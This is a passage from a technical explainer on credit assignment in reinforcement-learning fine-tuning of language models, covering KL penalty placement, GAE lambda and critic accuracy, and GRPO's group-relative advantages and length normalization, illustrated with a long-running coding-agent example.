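| Plain log ratio | Correct gradient, stable training | No restraint on average, unstable at several values of beta |
| GRPO's estimate | Biased gradient, partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient, stable training |

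Of the two stable options, putting the log ratio in the reward worked better. At a beta of 0.05, it improved accuracy over GRPO's version by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. The size of the gap probably depends on how far the model moves from its reference. Tang and Munos found almost no difference between correct and reversed gradients when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH with a small beta and the model stayed near its reference. When they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, a much larger move, the gradients that included later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

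Yao and colleagues report that GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed at all three model sizes they tried, which seems to contradict Shah's result. The likely cause is GRPO's normalization, which divides each attempt's score by the spread of scores in its group. If all eight of the coding agent's attempts fail, their test rewards are identical and the only spread comes from the penalty. Dividing by that spread cancels the penalty coefficient beta, so a beta of 0.001 has the same effect as a beta of 1. Shah's team avoided this in the MATH runs by subtracting the average score of the other attempts without dividing by the spread.

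To fix this, Yao and colleagues compute GRPO's advantage from the test results alone, then subtract β(ℓ_t + … + ℓ_L) from the advantage of each token t. On MATH500 this gave the best results at every model size. For the largest model, a 30B mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts was 96%, against 90% with the penalty in the loss and 92% with no penalty. The improvement was less consistent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, where the 4B model did better with the ordinary penalty in the loss (47% against 41%).

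An algorithm's name doesn't settle whether a setup puts the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard method with a critic, traditionally has it in the reward, as in InstructGPT, but *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) formulates both PPO and GRPO with the penalty in the loss. The configuration is more reliable. In the training libraries verl and SkyRL, the setting use_kl_in_reward determines where the penalty goes, and Shah and colleagues advise OpenRLHF users to leave use_kl_loss unset if they want it in the reward.

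### A reference model that moves

The calculations so far assume a reference that stays fixed for the whole run, but some setups replace it along the way. Ayoub and colleagues, for example, used a recent copy of the model as the reference in their discounting experiments.

If training reaches the optimal policy and then makes that policy the new reference, the next optimum multiplies by exp(R/β) again. After k rounds the result is

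π_k(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(kR/β)

If the reference is reset to the current model after each round, k rounds trained to their optimum produce the same policy as a single round with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k. With β at 0.5, the coding agent's pass rate would rise from 25% to 71% after one round, 95% after two and 99% after three. A moving reference therefore slows each step but doesn't cap the total distance from the original model. Reporting the penalty's strength requires the number of resets as well as β.

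The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the snapshot of the model that generated the current batch, because the models in those experiments start from scratch and have no earlier version worth staying near. Zhang's method also uses the sampling model as the reference. Agent runs finish at unpredictable times, so the attempts in one batch can come from different checkpoints, and the reference for each attempt is the checkpoint that generated it.

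Zhang's token-level version also has a slightly different target. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(A/β), where A is the token's ordinary advantage under the sampling model. For the two rival tokens with pass rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(0.1/0.5), or 1.22 instead of 1.28. This factor doesn't depend on the tokens' distance from the end either.

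### Pressure on length

The optimal KL-regularized policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing response by the same factor. If the reference model produces 10,000-token and 20,000-token solutions equally often, so does π*. A gamma below 1, by contrast, favours short passing responses over long ones.

A model in the middle of training is rarely at that optimum. Some of its divergence is unrelated to passing, such as a change in style that affects every sentence, and the penalty for this divergence grows with length. At 0.001 nats per token, it adds up to 0.05 nats over a 48-token summary and 20 nats over the coding agent's run. With beta at 0.5 and the penalty in the reward, the summary loses 0.024 and the agent loses 10, which is ten times the reward for passing. The model can reduce this penalty by writing less or by copying the reference more closely. A beta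 that worked for short answers can therefore be far too strong for an agent. Keeping this penalty below a tenth of the agent's reward for passing would require a beta below 0.005.

The choice of KL estimate also matters. GRPO's estimate is never negative, so its sum over later tokens tends to be largest for the first tokens of long responses, whatever those tokens were. Yao and colleagues use the plain log ratio, which can be positive or negative. They tried subtracting an average penalty proportional to the remaining length, but this didn't improve results. The loss-side version largely avoids the problem because each token's penalty covers only that token, and GRPO averages the loss over the response's length.

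### Recipes without the penalty

Some recent recipes leave the penalty out. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) gives the settings for two common baselines, GRPO with a beta of 0.001 and DAPO, a later variant, with no KL term. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO's developers dropped the term to let the model explore further and to save memory, since computing the penalty means running a second model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. The Prime-RL library appears to have removed its loss-side KL term.

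At the usual coefficients, removing the penalty may do little harm. With a beta of 0.001 in the reward, the 1.39 nats the coding agent needs to always pass would lower a reward of 1 by 0.0014. Shah and colleagues also found that lower values of beta gave higher accuracy on MATH, and that a run with no penalty did best on a code-reasoning task.

Some tests favor keeping the penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty got worse as training went on when the only reward came at the end. Yao and colleagues' 4B model solved 29% of the AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts when trained without a penalty and 47% when trained with one in the loss. Shah and colleagues also ran asynchronous training, in which the attempts come from versions of the model several updates old. Without a penalty, these runs were unstable, and either of the two stable versions of the penalty steadied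 them. Long agent runs usually need asynchronous training, so the case for dropping the penalty is weaker for the coding agent than for short mathematics answers. But the asynchronous tests behind this conclusion capped responses at 4,096 tokens.

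## How generalized advantage estimation spreads credit over tokens

With gamma at 1, the coding agent's reward horizon is all 20,000 tokens, and a KL penalty doesn't shorten it. The advantage estimator determines how directly the test result affects an early token's advantage. PPO and other methods with a critic usually use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), whose parameter lambda (λ) sets the credit window.

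### From prediction errors to GAE

GAE starts from the one-step prediction error at token t, which compares the critic's prediction before the token, V(s_t), with what follows it:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Suppose gamma is 1 and the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the agent opens the right file in turn 12. The error is +0.2. If the critic predicts 0.9 at the last token and the tests pass, the error there is +0.1.

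A single error is already an estimate of the advantage, but it relies entirely on the critic's next prediction. Adding up k errors in a row postpones that reliance. With gamma at 1, the predictions in between cancel:

δ_t + … + δ_{t+k−1} = r_t + … + r_{t+k−1} + V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these sums over every k, giving the k-step sum a weight of (1 − λ)λ^{k−1}. The error l steps ahead appears in every sum longer than l steps, and the weights of those sums add up to λ^l. With gamma restored, the average becomes

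Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

When λ = 0, the advantage estimate includes only the first temporal-difference error. When λ and γ are both 1, every value prediction except V(s_t) cancels, so the estimate for an episode with a single final reward R is R − V(s_t).

### The credit window

When γ = 1, the temporal-difference error l tokens later has a weight of λ^l in a token's advantage estimate. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is the usual figure for the length of the credit window. The table applies this formula to the coding agent.

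| Lambda | Window in tokens | Window in turns | Weight of an error 100 tokens later | Weight of the test result at the first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.006 | below 10^−445 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.37 | below 10^−87 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.90 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 0.99975 | 4,000 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.007 |
| 1 | no limit | all 40 | 1 | 1 |

Many PPO implementations default to λ = 0.95, which gives a window of 20 tokens, or 1/25 of a turn. The test result enters the sum only through the last TD error, so its weight is about 10^−11 even for the first token of turn 40.

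The default lambda comes from work by Schulman and colleagues, who trained simulated robots to walk. The robots got a reward at every 0.01-second step, with at most 2,000 steps per episode, and lambda values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. That setting is very different from training a language model that gets one reward after 20,000 tokens.

### Why lambda does not change the objective

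Gamma and lambda are easy to confuse because GAE multiplies them together. Setting γ = 0.95 and λ = 1 shrinks the weight of later errors by 5% per token, and so does setting γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

In the first setup, the objective penalizes length, and the critic learns to predict the reduced reward. In the second, the objective is still the pass rate, and the critic predicts the probability of passing. Lambda affects only how the algorithm estimates each token's contribution to the pass rate.

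If the critic is exact, lambda has no effect on the expected advantage at all. To see this, take any token after token t and average its error over everything that could happen next:

E[δ_{t+l} | s_{t+l}] = E[r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) | s_{t+l}] − V(s_{t+l}) = 0, for l ≥ 1

This is zero because the expected return from a state is, by definition, the average of the next reward plus the expected return after it. The average covers the model's next token and any tool output. The result holds in every state the agent could reach after token t, so all the later errors average to zero and only the first term of GAE remains:

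E[Â_t | s_t, a_t] = E[δ_t | s_t, a_t] = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) = A(s_t, a_t)

The average advantage here does not depend on λ. When the agent opens the right file, λ = 0 gives an advantage of 0.2 every time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.7 if the tests pass and −0.3 if they fail, and each happens half the time, so the average is also 0.2.

With an exact critic, the temporal-difference errors at different tokens are uncorrelated, so the variance of the advantage estimate is the sum over l of λ^{2l} times the variance of the error l tokens ahead. Lowering lambda then reduces noise without adding bias. Schulman and colleagues also describe gamma as a way to reduce noise in an undiscounted problem, but they point out that a gamma below 1 biases the gradient even with an exact critic, whereas a lambda below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate.

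### What a poor critic does

Real critics are inaccurate. Let ε_t be the critic's error at state s_t, meaning its prediction minus the true expected return. Substituting this into GAE adds the following to the expected advantage:

−ε_t + (1 − λ)(ε_{t+1} + λε_{t+2} + λ²ε_{t+3} + …)

The first term depends only on the text before token t, so it cancels in the policy gradient like any baseline. The rest, which disappears at λ = 1, is a weighted average of the critic's errors on the text after the token, with most of the weight within one credit window.

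Suppose the critic cannot tell the two files apart and predicts 0.3 for both until the agent runs a test in turn 14, about 1,000 tokens later. With λ = 0.95, the token that opened the right file in turn 12 gets an expected advantage of roughly 0 instead of 0.2, even though the reward horizon still covers that turn. The critic's prediction rises after the test, but the credit for that rise goes to the last few dozen tokens before it.

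The critic has a similar problem in training. Its target is usually its current prediction plus the GAE estimate, computed with the same lambda. If lambda is 1, this target is the return. If lambda is below 1, the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the critic's later predictions, so information about the final reward takes many updates to reach them.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found both problems when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. As is common, they initialized the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and gave lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose during a response, which gave the earliest tokens falsely positive advantages. Responses became much shorter, and the model solved only 5.6% of AIME problems.

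The researchers then trained the critic before the main run, on responses from a frozen model, and set the critic's lambda to 1 while leaving the policy's lambda below 1. With both changes the score rose to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. They also varied the policy's lambda alone:

| Policy lambda (critic lambda = 1) | AIME score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
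| 1 | 29.4% |

A window of 20 to 100 tokens therefore worked well on responses of up to several thousand tokens, provided the critic learned from the full return. The reward reached early tokens through the critic's predictions instead of directly.

### Setting lambda to 1

Other projects got good results by removing the window. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO with λ and γ both set to 1 and no KL penalty. Its 32B model beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), with a tenth of the training steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1. PPO with the same settings beat GRPO in the Logic-RL project, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

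Yuan's table suggests the opposite, as does *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where PPO at λ = 1 was unstable and needed far more steps than at lower values. Noise may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues used 128 problems with 64 responses each per update, which averages out much of the noise, while the unstable runs trained on only four problems. The studies also differ in models, data and critic training, so they don't show how large a batch λ = 1 needs.

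At λ = 1, the critic's only role is to set the baseline, and the difference between neighbouring tokens comes entirely from its predictions:

Â_t − Â_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the critic predicts the same value throughout a response, every token gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. Trained critics seem to come close to this. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) froze a 1.5B model, trained a PPO critic on its responses, and compared the critic's predictions with success rates from 20 fresh continuations of each partial response. On responses the critic hadn't seen, its average error was 0.161 at λ = 1 and 0.169 at λ = 0.95. Using the average score of the group of attempts as the prediction gave an error of 0.164. The critic's predictions clustered tightly around that group average.

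Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who also set lambda and gamma to 1 in their main runs, tested in *TPPO* whether a PPO critic correctly predicts if the chance of success rises or falls during a response. They measured success rates at nine points in each response and compared the changes between neighbouring points with the changes in the critic's predictions. The signs agreed 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, so the critic did no better than chance. In one response, the model made a false claim that cut its chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

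### Separate and length-dependent lambdas

Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep the critic's lambda at 1 and let the policy's lambda depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

The credit window is then αl tokens, or 5% of the response. For a 400-token response, λ is the usual 0.95 and the window is 20 tokens. For the coding agent's 20,000 tokens, λ is 0.999 and the window is 1,000 tokens, or two turns.

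This rule makes the window grow with the response, but the final reward still has almost no direct effect on the first token's advantage estimate. Its weight there is about e^{−1/α}, or 2 × 10^−9, whatever the response length, so early tokens still depend on the critic.

VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 with a 32B Qwen2.5 model, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO. Removing one component at a time lowered the score to 11 without critic pretraining, 33 without separate lambdas and 45 without the length rule. Four other changes, such as a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, contributed between 5 and 14 points each.

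The length rule has done less well in other groups' experiments. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt VAPO because no public code was available, and their version stopped improving after about 200 steps. They then tested the length rule alone with α = 0.2, which would give the coding agent a window of eight turns. It averaged 38.9% on four mathematics sets, against 38.8% for λ = 1. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of VAPO scored 2.6 points below ordinary PPO on a 4B model and matched it on an 8B model.

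Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, give a theoretical reason to expect limited gains from changing lambda, which reweights the differences between the critic's successive predictions but cannot add information those differences lack. Early in a long response, a token may change the chance of success so little that noise hides the difference. Neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions, so the critic may miss the sudden drop in value when one wrong step ruins a proof. Shao and Cheng ran no experiments, but the coin-toss result for PPO's critic fits their argument.

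### Letting credit fade by segment

Gong and colleagues instead change where the fading happens. Most tokens merely continue a phrase, and a prediction at each of them adds more error than information. Their method starts a new segment wherever the model wrote a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2, since such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. Credit fades by a factor of lambda only when it crosses into a new segment:

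Â_t = δ_t + λ_t·Â_{t+1}, where λ_t is λ if token t + 1 starts a segment and 1 otherwise

The credit window is now 1/(1 − λ) segments. If the coding agent's segments averaged 50 tokens, λ = 0.95 would give a window of about 1,000 tokens, and the test result would reach the first token with a weight of about 10^−9. The once-per-turn estimator from Ren and colleagues changes the unit again, from segments to turns.

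The researchers also prove an upper bound on the bias. They assume segments of equal length M and a critic whose error can grow exponentially with distance from the end of the response. The bound is then proportional to

1 + (1 − λ)/(e^{M/β} − λ)

where β sets how fast the error grows. The 1 comes from the critic's error before the token, which cancels in the gradient anyway. The second part shrinks as segments get longer.

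On an 8B Qwen3 model, the method averaged 41.0% on the four mathematics sets, about two points above the length rule and λ = 1. It also beat λ = 1 on 4B and 14B models. To check the advantages directly, the researchers ran 32 continuations from the start and end of sampled stretches of text and used the change in success rate as the reference. Segment-wise estimates correlated better with this reference than ordinary GAE estimates did at any λ. The comparison may slightly favor the method, because the reference gives every token in a stretch the same value.

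It is less clear how much the choice of boundaries matters. The paper reports in its appendix that even fixed segments of 200 tokens led to faster learning than λ = 1, but states in its conclusion that uniform segments failed to improve sample efficiency.

### Improving the critic

Wang and colleagues keep GAE and redesign the critic, using a property of pass-or-fail rewards. Each new token is evidence about whether the attempt will pass, so Bayes' rule gives the change in the probability of passing. In log-odds, log(V/(1 − V)), the change is a simple sum:

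logit V(s_{t+1}) − logit V(s_t) = log( Pr[a_t | s_t, pass] / Pr[a_t | s_t, fail] )

In turn 12 of the coding agent's run, 83% of the attempts that eventually pass open the right file, compared with 36% of those that fail. The log of the ratio between these percentages is 0.85, which equals the increase in log-odds when a probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

TPPO's critic therefore outputs one number per token, sums them over the response, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final pass or fail as an ordinary critic. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4B model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8B model. TPPO still beat PPO when the policy's λ was 0.95, and when λ was 0 and credit was assigned by segment. The researchers also trained a 9B model on multi-turn scientific coding, with agent runs of up to 20,000 tokens. It scored 73.1% on LiveCodeBench,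 against 57.6% with PPO and 61.9% before training.

The new critic is still weak in absolute terms. With the policy frozen, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. The gap widened to 4 to 7 percentage points during full training, and the advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting the overall level of the predictions right.

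Chen and colleagues estimate values without a critic network, using other attempts at the same problem. Numca groups attempts that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final rewards. Hista compares the model's internal representations of partial responses and averages the rewards of the most similar ones. The table shows the average error of the value estimates for a 3B model, measured against 20 continuations.

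| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group average, as in GRPO | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, after training on the same data | 0.187 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.194 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Three fresh continuations | 0.121 | 0.083 |

Some of the error in every row comes from the reference, since a success rate estimated from 20 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.11. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average mathematics scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points on Qwen2.5 base models. This is a much smaller gain than TPPO's, though the two papers used different baselines.

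### Checking a training setup

Two measurements show how far credit travels in a particular setup. The first is a plot of the weight of the final reward against token position. The most reliable way to get it is from the training code itself:

1. Take one finished attempt and hold the critic's predictions fixed.
2. Turn off advantage normalization, which rescales the numbers across the batch.
3. Run the code's advantage function with a final reward of 1, then again with 0.
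4. Subtract the second set of advantages from the first, and plot the difference at each token.

This also detects details that may not be visible in a configuration file, such as a λ that varies with length or code that counts the tool's output as extra steps. For the coding agent, λ = 1 gives every token a weight of 1. With λ = 0.95, the weight exceeds 0.05 only for the last 59 tokens, and with λ = 0.999 for the last 2,995, about six turns. Repeating the measurement on the critic's training targets shows whether the critic learns from the test result or mainly from its own predictions.

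A steep curve is harmless if the critic is accurate, so the second measurement compares the critic's predictions with real success rates. This means restoring the repository and transcript to several points in an attempt, letting the model continue many times from each, and recording how often the tests pass. The model and critic must come from the same checkpoint, because the real success rates change as the model does.

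The number of continuations limits what the check can detect. The rise from 0.3 to 0.5 in turn 12 is 1.7 standard errors with 32 continuations at each point and 3.3 with 128. Wang and colleagues used 128 at nine points per response. Doing the same for the coding agent would require generating about 11.5 million tokens per attempt. Starting with a few attempts and points at the beginning of turns takes less compute.

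The critic should at least be more accurate than a constant prediction of 0.25, the pass rate of the group, and its predictions should move in the same direction as the measured rates. If it fails both tests and the curve is steep, the updates to early tokens consist mostly of the critic's errors. Raising lambda replaces those errors with noise, which the developers can reduce by sampling more attempts at each bug.

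## Group-relative advantages that treat a whole sequence as one action

Many training setups have no critic, so they have no credit window to measure. GRPO, the best-known example, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the test result counts as much for the coding agent's first token as for its last. Some details of the training code change this equal weighting, even though no setting is called a horizon.

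### GRPO's advantage

For a group of G attempts with rewards R_1 to R_G, every token in attempt i gets

Â_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

*DeepSeekMath* used the group's own scores as the baseline to avoid training a critic. When two of the coding agent's eight attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Every token in a passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and every token in a failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, gives +1.62 and −0.54.

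With k passes in eight, the passing attempts get √((8 − k)/k) and the failing ones −√(k/(8 − k)):

| Passes in 8 | Each token in a passing attempt | Each token in a failing attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The formula has no gamma. Discounted returns differ from token to token, so giving every token the same advantage amounts to setting gamma to 1. Developers can still discount R_i itself, as Ayoub and colleagues did.

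The formula also makes the whole sequence the unit of credit. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

Σ_t Â_i ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) = Â_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

The right-hand side is the update for a single action y_i followed by a single reward. For the coding agent, that action is everything the model writes over 40 turns. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that browse websites from screenshots and describes each run as a bandit, a problem with one decision and no later states.

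### Is uniform credit biased?

GRPO penalizes the good decisions in a failing attempt along with the mistakes. This is a bias only if the errors don't average out over many attempts.

In turn 12, opening the right file leads to a pass half the time, so with a baseline of 0.25 its average credit, before dividing by the standard deviation, is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = +0.25. Opening the wrong file leads to a pass 10% of the time, for an average of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15. The true advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Both averages are 0.05 too high because the baseline of 0.25 is below the 0.3 chance of passing at that point. This shift cancels in the policy gradient because it is the same for every possible token, and the gap of 0.4 between the two files is correct. If a choice doesn't affect the outcome, such as between two ways of phrasing a comment, both options get the same average credit,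 so the average update favors neither.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove this in general. The correct update for a token uses the expected return after it. Adding the rewards that came earlier doesn't change the expected gradient, because they depend only on earlier text. The sum is the expected score of the whole response, and the score of any attempt that went through that token is an unbiased sample of it. The proof also covers rewards that occur before the last token. Each reasoning step could have its own unobserved reward, and the whole-response score would still give a valid gradient for every token as long as those rewards add up to it.

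The result depends on some conditions:

- The score has to equal the sum of the rewards in the objective, including any discount.
- The attempts have to come from the model that the code is updating.
- The baseline can't depend on the token it applies to, or on anything after it.
- No other multiplier on a token's update can depend on what happened after that token.

GRPO's group mean slightly violates the baseline condition because it includes each attempt's own reward. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for the coding agent and the same for every token. RLOO removes this factor by averaging only the other seven attempts' rewards.

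Stale attempts are a bigger problem for long runs. In principle, the training code can correct for them by weighting each attempt by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But if the new model makes each token 0.1% more likely, the ratio over 20,000 tokens is about 5 × 10^8. Training code commonly uses a separate ratio for each token and clips it. Han and Hu show that per-token ratios give the gradient of a substitute objective, in which an early token's credit reflects how the older model would have continued the attempt, and that clipping them generally adds bias when the group mean is the baseline. Neither error depends on how many tokens remain before the reward, so neither acts like a discount.

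### The price is variance

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) describes the group mean as a biased estimate of the expected return at every token after the first. This is correct, since the pass probability moves away from 0.25 as the coding agent works. But a wrong baseline doesn't bias the gradient, though it does add noise, which can be very large.

Exact token advantages add up to the attempt's result minus the starting pass probability, ignoring randomness in the tool output. In a passing attempt with 20,000 tokens and a starting pass probability of 0.25, they add up to 0.75. The group-relative method instead gives each token an advantage of 0.75.

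To roughly estimate the added variance, suppose every token's direction, ∇ log π, has the same typical size and is unrelated to the result. The variance of the update is then proportional to the sum of the squared advantages. With exact advantages, that sum averages 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the variance of the final result, however long the run is. With whole-sequence credit, it averages 20,000 × 0.1875 = 3,750, which is larger by a factor equal to the number of tokens. The real factor is smaller, because the direction is close to zero wherever the model was almost certain what to write. It is probably closer to the number of tokens where the model was uncertain.

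Giving every token the same credit keeps the coding agent's reward horizon at the full 20,000 tokens, but a small batch may contain too little signal for the agent to learn about its early choices.

### Dividing by length

GRPO's loss averages over the tokens in each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token's update is scaled by Â_i / L_i instead of Â_i. Dividing by L_i violates the condition on multipliers, because the final length depends on what comes after the token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified the resulting bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Short correct responses get stronger updates than long ones, and long incorrect responses get weaker penalties than short ones.

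The effect is the same as training on a score of Â_i / L_i. For the coding agent, a pass in 10,000 tokens gets twice the weight of a pass in 20,000, and a failure that takes 40,000 tokens is penalised a quarter as much as one that takes 10,000. A gamma below 1 also favours short passes, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for long failures, since a failure scores zero at any length. Every token within one attempt still gets equal weight, so dividing by length doesn't shorten the reward horizon. However, an early decision that leads to a long failure is penalised less than one that leads to a quick failure.

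Bai and colleagues found the same problem in code that divides by the number of steps. In WebGym, their training environment, failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, largely because failing agents continued until they reached the step limit. Dividing by the step count weakened the signal on failures by a factor of about 2.4. The agents' responses grew to around 240 tokens per step as their notes to themselves became more verbose.

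In a comparison, replacing the step count with a constant, 10, made runs shorter and left success rates essentially unchanged. The full method beat the previous best on unfamiliar websites (45.4% against 42.9%, and 7.1% against 4.8% on the hardest tasks). The paper credits the constant for the gains on harder tasks, but that is hard to reconcile with its own comparison, and all its results come from single training runs.

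For short answers, the evidence for the bias is weaker:

- *R²PO* (2026) found that incorrect answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO while correct ones stayed near 212, on just 100 grade-school problems.
- *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports longer outputs when a model trains on both correct and incorrect responses than when it trains only on correct ones.
- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is minor, because updates from good and bad samples roughly balance, and that it matters more in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole response.

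The bias probably matters most for agents, whose failures can be several times longer than their successes.

Dr. GRPO, the fix from Liu and colleagues, removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. DAPO also gives each token equal weight, because it averages over all the tokens of all the responses (*λ-GRPO*, 2025, which is a different method from GRPO-λ). Liu and colleagues found the same bias in several popular PPO implementations, which divide by response length although PPO's written objective doesn't. A typical symptom of this bias is that responses gradually get longer while accuracy stays flat, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026).

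### Dividing by the standard deviation

He and colleagues treat normalization as a rescaling of the learning rate that does not change the expected gradient. This holds when the whole batch shares one standard deviation. GRPO computes one per prompt, so it multiplies the raw differences by 3.0 when one attempt in eight passes and by 2.0 when four do. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. The rescaling does not affect how credit spreads within an attempt.

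If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean, so the group gives no gradient. At a 25% pass rate, this happens to about 10% of the coding agent's groups (0.75^8). On the task that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 12,500 would contain a pass. Bai and colleagues skip groups that all pass or all fail, and wait for 16 mixed groups before each update. This keeps every batch full, but the hardest tasks may never appear in one. A configuration can have a reward horizon of 20,000 tokens while every attempt that changes the model is much shorter, so it's worth logging the lengths of attempts in mixed groups.

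### A leftover lambda

Some codebases compute GRPO's advantage with their existing PPO code. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the documentation for Bai and colleagues' system, describes a pipeline that puts the advantage on the last token of each turn and then runs GAE backwards over the turn with gamma and lambda both at 1, so every token in the turn gets the same advantage. If a developer left lambda at PPO's usual 0.95, the advantage would fade as quickly as it does in PPO, but with no critic to compensate, and early tokens in each turn would receive almost no training signal.

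### Changing the weights

Several methods try to give tokens more specific credit without a critic. The main question for each is whether it changes the objective, the estimate of each token's advantage, or only the weight on each position. A weight that depends only on the text before a token scales the token's true advantage and changes how fast the model learns that choice, while a weight that depends on the outcome can change what the model learns.

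Parthasarathi and colleagues' GRPO-λ changes only the weights. They rewrite GAE so that each prediction error updates the current token and, with fading strength, the tokens before it. With no critic to supply prediction errors, they use GRPO's advantage, which is the same at every token. Adding up the contributions, token t gets a total weight of

Â · (1 − λ^(L − t + 1)) / (1 − λ)

With a lambda of 0.99, this is close to 100Â for nearly every token and falls to Â at the last one. Only about the last 300 of the coding agent's 20,000 tokens differ noticeably from the rest, so the result is close to GRPO with larger updates. Lambda also means something different here than in GAE, since setting it to 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

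Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.9% to 45.1% for a 7B model and from 14.2% to 20.0% for a 3B model. Better credit assignment may not be the reason, because a simpler version of the method that lowers the weight of the first tokens instead of the last performed about the same. Training also limited negative advantages to −0.1, which would cut the penalty on the coding agent's failures by more than 80%.

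*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* uses entropy-based discounts that accumulate from the start of a response, and these also change only the weights. The selective version discounts only failing attempts, so its weights depend on the outcome. Suppose the coding agent's entropy averages 0.24 nats per token, or 0.02 after the method divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With the paper's alpha of 0.5, the weight falls by a factor of e every 100 tokens. A mistake in turn 30 of a failing attempt would get almost no penalty.

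The experiments used responses of at most 512 tokens, where this matters less. On 500 grade-school problems, the 3B model scored 84.6% with both GRPO and the selective version. The 1.5B model scored 66.0% with GRPO and 68.6% with the selective version, with margins of error of about four points. The paper's main result is a 3.6-fold drop in the variance of training rewards for the 3B model. For the 1.5B model, the selective version's variance was higher than the baseline's, but the baseline figures are identical to the 3B model's, which looks like a copying error.

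### Changing the estimate

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, estimate the advantage of each stretch of text directly. They split a response at tokens to which the model gave a low probability, sample nine fresh continuations from each boundary, and use the change in success rate between boundaries as the advantage. This keeps the objective and replaces the estimate. They also update only the low-probability tokens, which is a change in weights, and they tested the two parts separately with a 1.1B model on GSM8K:

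| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 45.7% |
| GRPO, updating only low-probability tokens | 53.6% |
| Segment advantages, updating all tokens | 55.0% |
| Segment advantages, updating only low-probability tokens | 56.7% |

Most of the gain was available from the reweighting alone, which needs no extra sampling.

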